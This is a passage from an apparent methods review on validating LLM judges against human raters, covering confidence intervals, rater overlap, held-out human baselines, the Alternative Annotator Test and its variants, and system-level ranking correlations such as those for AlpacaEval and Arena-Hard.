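Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested whether language models abandon a position when someone attacks it with philosophical arguments. Their judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.514 with human labels on 152 items. Two people both labelled 30 of those items, agreeing on 21, with a kappa of 0.395. On those 30 items, the judge's kappa with the people was 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error probably comes from ambiguity near the boundary between labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge.

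The interval around 0.395 is about 0.06 to 0.73. At the lower end, the two people agree barely more often than they would by chance, and the task may be too vague for anyone to grade. At the upper end, they agree well and the judge falls clearly short of them. Narrowing the margin to 0.10 either way would take about 330 shared items. The type of disagreement better supports the ambiguity explanation, since the judge and the human labels were two points apart on a three-point scale for only 2.6% of the 152 items.

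EUDAIMONIA has the same problem in a milder form. It reports a kappa of 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge, and treats the two as approximately equal. The human figure comes from 90 items, so its confidence interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.90. The judge could therefore agree with people as much as they agree with one another, or much less.

When two raters share only a few responses, there is sometimes no usable measure of their agreement. In *The Granularity Gap*, one pair of raters shared only 18 responses, and one of them gave all 18 the same label, so kappa could not measure their agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine raters and 300 responses, which was enough to measure human agreement precisely. Correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, and the Fisher interval for a single correlation of that size is about 0.96 to 0.97.

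### How many items raters should share

Evaluators often save money by dividing a validation set among several people, so only some items, called the overlap, have labels from more than one person. According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), evaluators with a 5% overlap can be wrong 25% of the time about whether to deploy a judge. When choosing the best of ten candidate judges, they can be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a blind guess.

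The advice is to aim for an overlap of about 25% unless the judge is close to the borderline, and to spread the overlap across informative groups of items instead of choosing it at random. Spreading it this way can halve the rate at which evaluators reject good judges. These figures are second-hand, and SnipVote does not give the number of items behind them. The margin of error depends more on that number than on the percentage, since a 5% overlap is 20 items out of 400 but 200 out of 4,000.

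Other studies use similar or larger overlaps. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), whose two authors both scored all 4,134 responses, calls for an overlap of at least 20% in any extension of the work that uses crowdworkers. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) planned for all three of its analysts to rate a shared block of 100 items and for each to rate about 50 more alone. This covered 250 items with about 450 ratings instead of the 750 needed for everyone to rate everything, but the 150 items with one rating have noisier human labels than the 100 with three.

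Items sometimes get fewer raters than planned. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, only 60% of items reached the target of three raters, and some of the statistics the researchers had preregistered became impractical. They recommend releasing items in batches and opening each new batch only when every item in the previous one has enough ratings.

### Variation between runs of the judge

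Most judges can give different verdicts on the same item, so another run of the same study would produce a slightly different figure. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how consistent each of their three judges was between runs. On SummaC, a collection of summaries labelled for factual errors, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Some of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were much more consistent.

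The overall figures moved much less than the individual verdicts. Between runs, balanced accuracy on SummaC had a standard deviation of 0.32 points for Qwen and 2.06 points for Llama. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a large test set, but less so in a small one. Suppose a judge always matches the panel on 80% of items and has a 50% chance of matching it on each of the rest. Its agreement would average 90%, and a run would typically fall within 6 points of that average with 50 items and within 1.4 points with 1,000.

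A Wilson interval from a single run already includes this variation if the judge's random changes on different items are unrelated. Extra runs can therefore narrow the interval. For the judge just described, one run on 50 items has a margin of about 8 points, and averaging the agreement over three runs reduces it to under 7. More runs could not bring it below about 5.5, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Extra runs are usually worth doing because running a judge is cheap compared with paying people, but the interval should count three runs on 100 items as 100 items, not 300.

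Taking the majority verdict of several runs creates a new and often better judge, which averaging their agreement does not do. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, the majority of three runs scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than an average single run. A team that validates the majority verdict should also use it afterwards.

### Choosing which items people label

Sometimes there are too few qualified people to label a large sample. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, faced this with COBOL and other old programming languages that few experts still know. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to get more from a few labels by choosing the items carefully. Their method uses other language models as stand-ins for people:

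1. The judge and several other models score every item. The other models' scores are called synthetic labels.
2. A computer calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows, and repeats the calculation on each.
4. It keeps the subset whose result is closest to the result for the full set.
5. People label that subset, and the evaluators calculate the judge's agreement with them.

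Because the choice comes before anyone has seen a human label, evaluators cannot use it to pick items that flatter the judge.

Unell and colleagues tested the method on 15 sets of human ratings, which they call datasets, for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The sets came from four collections of text. Five models each judged all 15 sets, making 75 combinations with 40 trials each. The researchers cut each collection to 300 labelled items, gave the method 5 to 50 labels, and measured how far each estimate fell from the figure for all 300.

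The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, with reductions ranging from 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha to 26.7% for the intraclass correlation. Reaching a given level of error took 32.5% fewer labels on average. In a medical example, 25 labels were enough where random selection needed 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that saved $1,041.67.

The benefit for a single study is less certain. Metric Match's average error over the 40 trials was smaller than random selection's in 83.8% of combinations. In single trials, it was closer than random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels the rate was between 46.5% and 52.8%, depending on the statistic. These results are compatible if the method mostly prevents very bad samples and makes little difference to ordinary ones. That protection is useful with a budget for ten labels, but there is much less reason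 to use the method with 50.

The method assumes that a subset which misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people. This can fail if the models share a bias. If they all favour long answers and people do not, their agreement with one another reveals little about which items would expose the problem. Metric Match did worse than random selection in some combinations, which Unell and colleagues attribute to failures of this assumption. The selected items are also not a simple random sample, so Fisher's interval does not strictly apply to the result.

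Stratified sampling is an alternative that still draws items at random. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search. Evaluators divide the items into groups, sample randomly within each group and weight the results by each group's share of all the items. Suppose a judge passes 90% of answers, and people check 100 passes and 100 failures. If they agree with 95 of the passes and 70 of the failures, overall agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. Without weighting, it would be 82.5%. In Metric Match's experiments, an unweighted version that sampled evenly across the judge's scores did worse than Metric Match.

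### Setting the number of items

The same formulas, used in reverse, give the number of items needed for a chosen margin. The table assumes independent items.

| Expected result | Margin wanted | Items needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement | 5 points | 140 |
| 90% agreement | 3 points | 385 |
| Correlation of 0.70 | 0.10 | 105 |
| Correlation of 0.70 | 0.05 | 405 |
| Kappa of 0.80, labels evenly split | 0.10 | 140 |
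| Kappa of 0.44, 90% of answers pass | 0.10 | 835 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, 10% of answers fail | 10 points | 620 (62 failures) |

A team that wants to validate a judge of summaries could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the statistic and the lowest acceptable value before collecting labels. Here the team requires 85% agreement.
2. Estimate the likely result from a small pilot, and allow for bad luck. If the true figure is 90%, a sample of 140 has only about a one-in-three chance of producing an interval that lies wholly above 85%. With 365 items, the chance is about 80%.
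3. Correct for groups. With four summaries of each article and a ρ of 0.2, the team would need 1.6 times as many summaries, or about 585. Using one summary per article avoids the increase.
4. Repeat the calculation for every subgroup and rare label that will have its own figure.
5. Set the overlap as a number of items. If the raters' kappa is likely to be about 0.70 with evenly split labels, 200 shared items give a margin of 0.10. A quarter of the 365 items would give a margin of about 0.15. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test for panels in which each person labels only a few items, also needs more items when labels are binary or few people label each item.
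6. Fix the total in advance. A team that checks the figure after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good enough will tend to stop on a lucky batch.

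## Comparing the judge with a human rater on equal terms

Whether 85% agreement with people is good for a judge depends on how often people agree with each other on the same task. Many papers therefore claim that their judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This comparison is fair only if the judge and the human rater are scored against the same kind of target on the same items, and often they aren't.

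### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

In the best-known version of the claim, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, while people agreed with one another on 81%.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and six models of very different strength answered them all. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of answers for at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two graders, picked at random, vote the same way on a random question.

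| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First answers, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-ups, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-ups, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |

GPT-4's lead is small and varies by row. The 85% for first answers comes from 859 votes and the 81% from 479. If every vote were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 8 points, but many votes share a question, so the true interval is wider. The figures support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but not that it did better.

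Dropping ties removes about a third of the votes, but not the same ones from each column. The GPT-4 column excludes pairs on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts, which are probably the hard ones, while the human column excludes pairs that people called a tie. This matters because agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart.

The vote collection also exposed raters to the judge. Whenever someone disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed them GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the agreement figures use the votes from before or after this step. In the worst case, with every changed vote included, the original 85% would have been about 77%. (Changed votes would have affected the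 81% as well, so this is only a rough bound.)

All these figures compare one voter with another. An appendix instead compares GPT-4 and single raters with the majority vote, and the order reverses. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the majority on 85% of first answers and a single rater matched it on 90%. This comparison probably favours the human raters, since Zheng and colleagues do not mention removing the rater's own vote from the majority.

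GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of non-tied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The study gives no human agreement rate to compare this with. The researchers released the expert votes for MT-Bench, which let others retest the claim, with less favourable results.

### How averaging the raters favours the judge

Many later studies measure how well the judge agrees with a label pooled from several raters, then compare that with the agreement between single raters. This gives the judge an easier task than the raters, because pooling cancels out some of their random errors and makes the label less noisy than one person's score.

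An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each rater's score is an ideal consensus score (the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give) plus random noise. The noise varies as much as the ideal scores do, so half the variation in one rater's scores is real. A single rater's reliability is therefore 0.5, and so is the correlation between any two raters. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with the ideal scores, the judge is almost exactly as good as a typical rater, whose scores correlate with them at 0.71.

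| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater and another rater | 0.50 |
| Judge and one rater | 0.49 |
| Judge and the mean of three raters | 0.61 |
| Judge and the mean of two raters | 0.57 |
| Held-out rater and the mean of the other two | 0.58 |

A paper that reported 0.61 for the judge and 0.50 for people would seem to show that the judge is better than a human rater. The judge's lead disappears under either of two fair comparisons. The researchers can compare both the judge and people with single raters, which gives 0.49 for the judge and 0.50 for people. Or they can hold out one rater at a time and compare both the judge and that rater with the mean of the others, which gives 0.57 for the judge and 0.58 for people.

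The mismatch can also hide that a judge is clearly worse than a human rater. A judge that correlated at only 0.58 with the ideal scores would correlate at 0.50 with the mean of three raters, and so would appear to be as good as a human rater.

### The highest correlation a judge can reach

The same model gives a limit for any judge. Averaging k raters leaves the variation in the ideal scores alone and divides the variation from noise by k. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean is:

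panel reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters with r = 0.5, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so 75% of the variation in their mean is real. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. A perfect judge, which gave every item its ideal score, would account for 75% of the variation in the panel's mean, so its correlation with the panel would be √0.75, or 0.87:

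highest expected correlation = √(panel reliability)

For other judges, the expected correlation with the panel is the judge's correlation with the ideal scores multiplied by this ceiling. A judge that correlates at 0.70 with the ideal scores therefore has an expected correlation of 0.61 with the panel (0.70 × 0.87). The ceiling is 0.71 with one rater and 0.95 with ten.

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the judge tracks the ideal scores. The accuracy of the result depends on how accurately reliability is estimated. If r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the ceiling for three raters is between 0.75 and 0.94, and a judge's observed correlation of 0.61 could mean a correlation with the ideal scores of anywhere from 0.65 to 0.81. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to one another and to the judge's. Even a consistent panel may be measuring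 the wrong thing.

Some low correlations look less bad when compared with their ceilings. In the study of legal reasoning described earlier, the judges' correlations with the panel were 0.16 to 0.33, but treating the raters' alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one rater gives a ceiling of about 0.48.

### The held-out human baseline in practice

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the fairer comparison can reverse a published result. The paper used three sets of human ratings from software engineering: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 descriptions of code changes (commit messages) with six each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability. For each set, it used the judge that the original study had found best.

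Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The raw gap is the alpha among the human raters minus the alpha between the judge and the raters' median. The matched gap replaces the alpha among the raters with a held-out human baseline, which compares each rater in turn with the median of the others. The table shows five of the nine comparisons.

| What people rated | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and the rest | Judge and panel |
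|---|---|---|---|
| Code summary: adequate content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Code summary: adequate content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge scores above the raw human figure but below the held-out rater. The human baseline changes most for readability, where the nine raters agreed poorly and averaging their ratings helped a lot. It changes least for Java summaries, where holding out one of three raters leaves only two to average.

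People were ahead in all nine matched comparisons, but the 0.12 difference for readability was not statistically significant, and the 0.03 difference for explaining why code changed is too small to matter much in practice.

The baseline still slightly favours the judge, because the judge is scored against the median of the whole panel, while each held-out rater is scored against the median of a panel with one fewer person. In the invented example, the judge scores 0.61 against the whole panel and 0.57 against the smaller panels. Anyone with the individual labels can remove this advantage by scoring the judge and each held-out rater against the same remaining raters.

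Treating the judge as one more rater avoids pooling. He and colleagues calculated alpha between the judge and each person, then compared the average with the average alpha for pairs of people. Pairs of people again had the higher average in all nine comparisons, and the confidence interval included zero only for readability.

Han and colleagues used a version of this idea as the second test for their 54 judges. They averaged each judge's kappa with the three human experts, then calculated how many standard deviations (the z-score) that was from the average kappa between the experts. A judge passed if its average was less than one standard deviation below the experts' average. However, the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, and the more their kappas happen to differ, the easier it is for a judge to pass.

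The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the human average of 0.801. Qwen3-30B had a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average near 0.78. Han and colleagues write that the average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of people, so it should be the same for every judge. Only five of the 20 highest-ranked judges had a kappa of at least 0.801.

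### Items on which people disagree

Elangovan and colleagues warned that, on disputed items, a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with each other. They recommended reporting agreement separately for items with high and low human consensus. Separate figures show variation that an overall figure hides, but they can also mislead.

Suppose three people answer yes or no, and researchers look only at the items on which the people split two to one. One of the three pairs agrees on each item, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that flips a coin matches the majority half the time and appears to beat people by 17 points. Comparing each rater with the other two also gives 33% if a tie counts as half a match, because the dissenter disagrees with both of the others, who each face a tie. Selecting items on which these people disagreed guarantees that their agreement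 will be low, but the selection does not depend on the judge's answers.

He and colleagues found a real advantage for the judge in the code summaries. On summaries where all three raters gave different content scores, the original judge, GPT-4-turbo, had an alpha of 0.45 with the panel for Java and 0.41 for Python, while human agreement was close to zero. The matched gap favoured the judge by 0.43 in both languages and was statistically significant.

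They then had one rater act as the judge and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two people, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater gets a bigger lead in the same position, so GPT-4-turbo's original lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

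With six raters, researchers can avoid this problem by using three to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement. He and colleagues did this for the commit messages, averaging over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. On disputed explanations of why code changed, GPT-4 scored 0.24 above the raw human figure. The lead fell to 0.06 with the held-out baseline and to 0.03 with separate groups of raters, which is effectively level.

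Selecting items on which all the human raters agreed biases the comparison against the judge. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 by construction, so a judge that ever disagrees with the raters will score lower. When only the other five raters' labels determined which commit messages counted as unanimous, the held-out rater's alpha on those messages was 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both, so at least part of its shortfall on clear cases is real.

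### Newer judges on the same ratings

He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than the original judges, though their makers have since released stronger models. They added CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine scores from several AI agents or judging strategies. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because a leading model would have cost too much.

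None of the five agreed with the panel more closely than the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. For readability, the three newer models had alphas of 0.17 to 0.19, well below the held-out rater's 0.40. CodeVisionary reached 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, and neither differed significantly from the held-out rater. But CodeVisionary's lead of 0.16 over the held-out rater was significant when both were scored against the same eight people.

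That success did not carry over to other tasks. On explanations of why code changed, SE-Jury's alpha was −0.04, while a held-out rater's was 0.78. CodeVisionary matched people on the conciseness of code summaries but scored 0.02 and 0.09 on their fluency, against human baselines above 0.5. A team that chose either system for its readability result would have picked a poor judge of most other qualities. The newer models ran with prompts written for older judges, so better prompts might raise their scores.

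To rank many judges with one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It places a judge on a scale where 0 is a random scorer and 1 is a typical human rater:

HCA = Σ w(random distance − judge's distance) / Σ w(random distance − human distance)

Each distance is the average number of points between two scores for an item. The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if that is negative, so items that people agree on count more.

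In the paper's worked example, three raters each give the first item a 5. The human distance is 0, a random scorer would be 2 points away on average, and a judge that answers 4 is 1 point away. The raters give the second item 4, 4 and 3, so the human distance is 0.67, the random distance is 1.33, and the judge's 4 is 0.33 away. They give the third item 1, 3 and 5. This item is dropped because the raters disagree with each other more than a random scorer would disagree with them. HCA is then (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60.

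GPT-4 scored 0.87 for why code changed and 0.75 for what changed. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 for readability, but people's ratings there were so inconsistent that the human and random reference points were close together. Also, a score above 1 means only that the judge was closer to the raters than they were to one another.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A held-out baseline shows how the judge compares with a person, but not whether the difference is small enough to accept. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a pass-or-fail test. The test requires at least three people to have labelled the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items.

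1. Hold out one person. For each item, calculate how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and do the same for the person held out. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the held-out person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance, called epsilon, from the person's share, because the judge is cheaper. Use a one-sided t-test to decide whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the result.
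4. Repeat for each person and adjust for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people the judge beat in this way. The judge passes at 0.5 or more.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge matches the other experts better than the held-out expert does on 15, the held-out expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 80% and the expert's is 85%. With a tolerance of 0.2, the judge wins comfortably, although the expert did better on more items. With a tolerance of 0.1, the result is not significant and the judge loses.

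Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. At least five of the six passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews and on the framing of climate articles. None passed on SummEval with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four labelled examples. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting.

The exception was MT-Bench, where the comparison used votes from three of its experts on 120 pairs of conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, and the experts matched each other 66% of the time. By the usual comparison, GPT-4o agreed with the experts as well as they agreed among themselves, yet it beat none of them in the test, even with a tolerance of 0.2. Each expert had labelled only about 82 of the items, and most items had two votes, so the failure may be due to too little data as much as to a weak judge.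 Still, the result shows that similar agreement rates are not enough to justify replacing human raters with an LLM.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance. The models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore set the tolerance before running the judge, and readers should check whether the judge would still pass with a smaller one.

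A poor judge can also pass when most of the labels are the same. SummEval's experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

### A version for raters who share few items

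Many datasets cannot meet the requirement that the same people label every item. Crowdworkers may stop after a handful, and some releases omit rater codes. *AltRA-Test*, whose authors include Calderon, Reichart and Dror, removes the requirement by replacing single labels instead of whole raters. In its usual form, the test works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items and pick three human labels at random for each.
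2. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin.
5. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin varies by task and is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. The judge is in two of the three pairs of labels in each mixed panel, so an average alpha of about 0.54 between the judge and single raters would put the panel's alpha at about 0.56.

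In simulated data with known right answers, the method passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate, using 200 items. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the more accurate judges. At the same rate of wrong passes, it passed more good judges than the 2025 test did.

One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains small photographs and also has known answers. Its human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

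Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed when the prompt told the model to reason before answering. The number rises to 95 if each judge uses whichever prompt worked best, but this gives every judge up to five chances to pass. A team that tries several prompts should confirm its choice on items it has not used before.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human raters' alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the judge raised the panel's alpha, so the judge agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other.

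### What a pass justifies

Passing either test is evidence that the judge can stand in for one more rater from the same pool, on items like those tested, with a loss the researchers have accepted. That evidence is less valuable if the raters are careless or their instructions vague, because matching them is then easy. *AltRA-Test* reports simulations in which a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and it recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish inter-rater agreement with the result and to use a smaller tolerance when agreement is low.

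Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the ratings are categories, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If most of the panel overlooks an error, a judge that catches it scores lower than one that also misses it.

A judge can also pass against the whole pool of raters but match some of them poorly. On the DICES safety ratings, four judges passed when the labels came from all the raters. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing within a group requires at least three labels from that group for every item.

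A judge that is as good as one rater may still be worse than a panel. In the invented example, the judge's correlation with the ideal scores was 0.70 and a single rater's was 0.71, so the judge could reasonably replace one person. But the mean of three people correlates at 0.87, so a team that replaced all three with the judge would lose much of its accuracy. Running the judge three times would not restore it, because repeated runs share the judge's systematic errors. A team that relies on three raters per item should therefore compare the judge with the mean of three people. This takes at least four raters, so that one can be held out to check the other three.

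## Correlations between rankings of models

Some benchmarks report correlations above 0.9 between their LLM judge and human preference, much higher than most correlations for single items. The higher figures are usually system-level correlations. To calculate one, evaluators average the judge's scores and the human scores separately for each model, then correlate the two lists of averages. If ten models each give 100 answers, an item-level correlation has 1,000 data points and a system-level correlation has ten.

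### What averaging removes

Averaging over answers, like averaging over raters, raises the correlation because random errors cancel out. Suppose the true quality of the models has a variance of V, and every score that a judge or a person gives to one answer adds unrelated noise with a variance of E. With n answers per model, the expected correlation is:

system-level correlation = V / (V + E/n)

If V is 1 and E is 9, the correlation is 0.10 on single answers and 0.92 with 100 answers per model.

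Averaging over many answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for particular models, because the preference affects every answer from those models. Suppose the judge also favours some models for reasons that people don't share, which adds a variance of 0.5 to its averages. The item-level correlation is still about 0.10, but the system-level correlation falls to 0.76, and no number of answers could raise it above 0.82. A low item-level correlation therefore doesn't show whether the ranking will be right.

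*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between judges and people on 300 samples of model behaviour, both for single samples and for each model's average. On single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. With averages for each of the 25 models, the correlation for guardedness rose to 0.78, but it was only 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 samples and the human averages still covered 300. One likely reason is that when judges and people score the same dozen or so samples per model, chance differences in those samples shift both averages in the same direction. The 0.63 is the better guide to how well the judges' averages over all the samples agree with people, and those are the scores a benchmark would publish.

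### Ten models are a small sample

Fisher's formula, applied to models instead of items, gives an interval of about 0.62 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90 over ten models. With 20 models, the interval is 0.76 to 0.96. Collecting more answers from the same ten models makes their averages more precise, but it doesn't show how the judge would rank other models. (Researchers rarely choose models at random, so even these intervals are only a guide.)

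Summarisation researchers had this problem before LLM judges were common. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) calculated confidence intervals for the correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings, and found them "rather wide". For one version of ROUGE, a metric that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, the interval on SummEval's 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), calculated each system's metric scores on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had judged. This narrowed the intervals on SummEval by 51% on average. Running an LLM judge on every available item should also narrow the intervals, although the noise in the human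 averages would remain.

### Weak models and the top of the ranking

A judge can get a high correlation by recognising bad models while putting the good ones in the wrong order. For example, people might rank four strong models A, B, C, D, while the judge ranks them D, C, B, A. The correlation rises if evaluators add weak models that the judge places below the strong ones and in the same order as people do.

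| Weak models added | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 2 | 0.43 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 4 | 0.76 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| 6 | 0.88 | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| 10 | 0.96 | 85 of 91 (93%) |

The judge never improves, and anyone who used it to pick the best model would get the fourth best.

One or two very weak systems can be enough to produce a high Pearson correlation, because it uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed this with data from the 2019 WMT translation competition. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores over 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without the two worst outliers. For English–Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered the correlation of BLEU, then the standard translation metric, from 0.85 to 0.58.

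Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, using medians because an extreme score would distort a mean:

z = (score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They remove any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. If six systems score 80, 78, 77, 75, 74 and 40, the median is 76 and the median distance from it is 2. The system that scored 40 then has a z of about −12 and is removed, while the one that scored 80 has a z of 1.3 and is kept. Evaluators should report the correlation with and without the outliers, because a metric's score for an outlier can also be badly wrong, which lowers the correlation. Removing one outlier raised BLEU's correlation for Gujarati–English from 0.83 to 0.97.

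Correlations computed over only the best few systems can also be unreliable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four. These groups share three of their four systems, so neither figure is good evidence of how well BLEU agrees with people.

### Pairwise ranking accuracy

A more readable alternative is pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of models that the judge and people put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (1 + Kendall's tau) / 2. A tau of 0.80 over 20 models therefore means that the judge orders 171 of the 190 pairs the same way people do.

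Pairwise accuracy is most useful when evaluators split it by how far apart the models' scores are. Deutsch and colleagues found that a typical published improvement in summarisation was 0.5 ROUGE points. Among SummEval systems that close together, ROUGE had a tau of 0.08 with human judgments, which means it ordered about 54% of pairs correctly. BERTScore, a newer metric, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs but 0.42 over the closest fifth, which contains only 24 pairs. The researchers warn that the human scores may be too noisy to separate such similar systems.

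Some pairs of models have no clear winner, and a judge should not be penalized on those pairs. Mathur and colleagues therefore tested whether each difference was statistically significant in the human ratings as well as in the metric's scores. Among pairs whose BLEU scores differed significantly but by no more than three points, more than half showed no significant difference in human ratings.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

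Chatbot Arena converts its visitors' votes into a rating for each model. In 2024, researchers cited high correlations with Arena as evidence for AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, and Arena-Hard, a new one.

AlpacaEval gives each model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own and estimates the chance that the model's answer is better. The average of these estimates is the model's win rate. The judge favoured long answers. One version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

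Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the win rates, which were 41.9% and 51.6% for the same two prompts. The Spearman correlation with Arena ratings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

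Although the correlation changed little, some models' rankings changed a lot. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places on AlpacaEval's full leaderboard of more than 120 models. The earlier rankings had a correlation of 0.94 despite a serious bias against this model.

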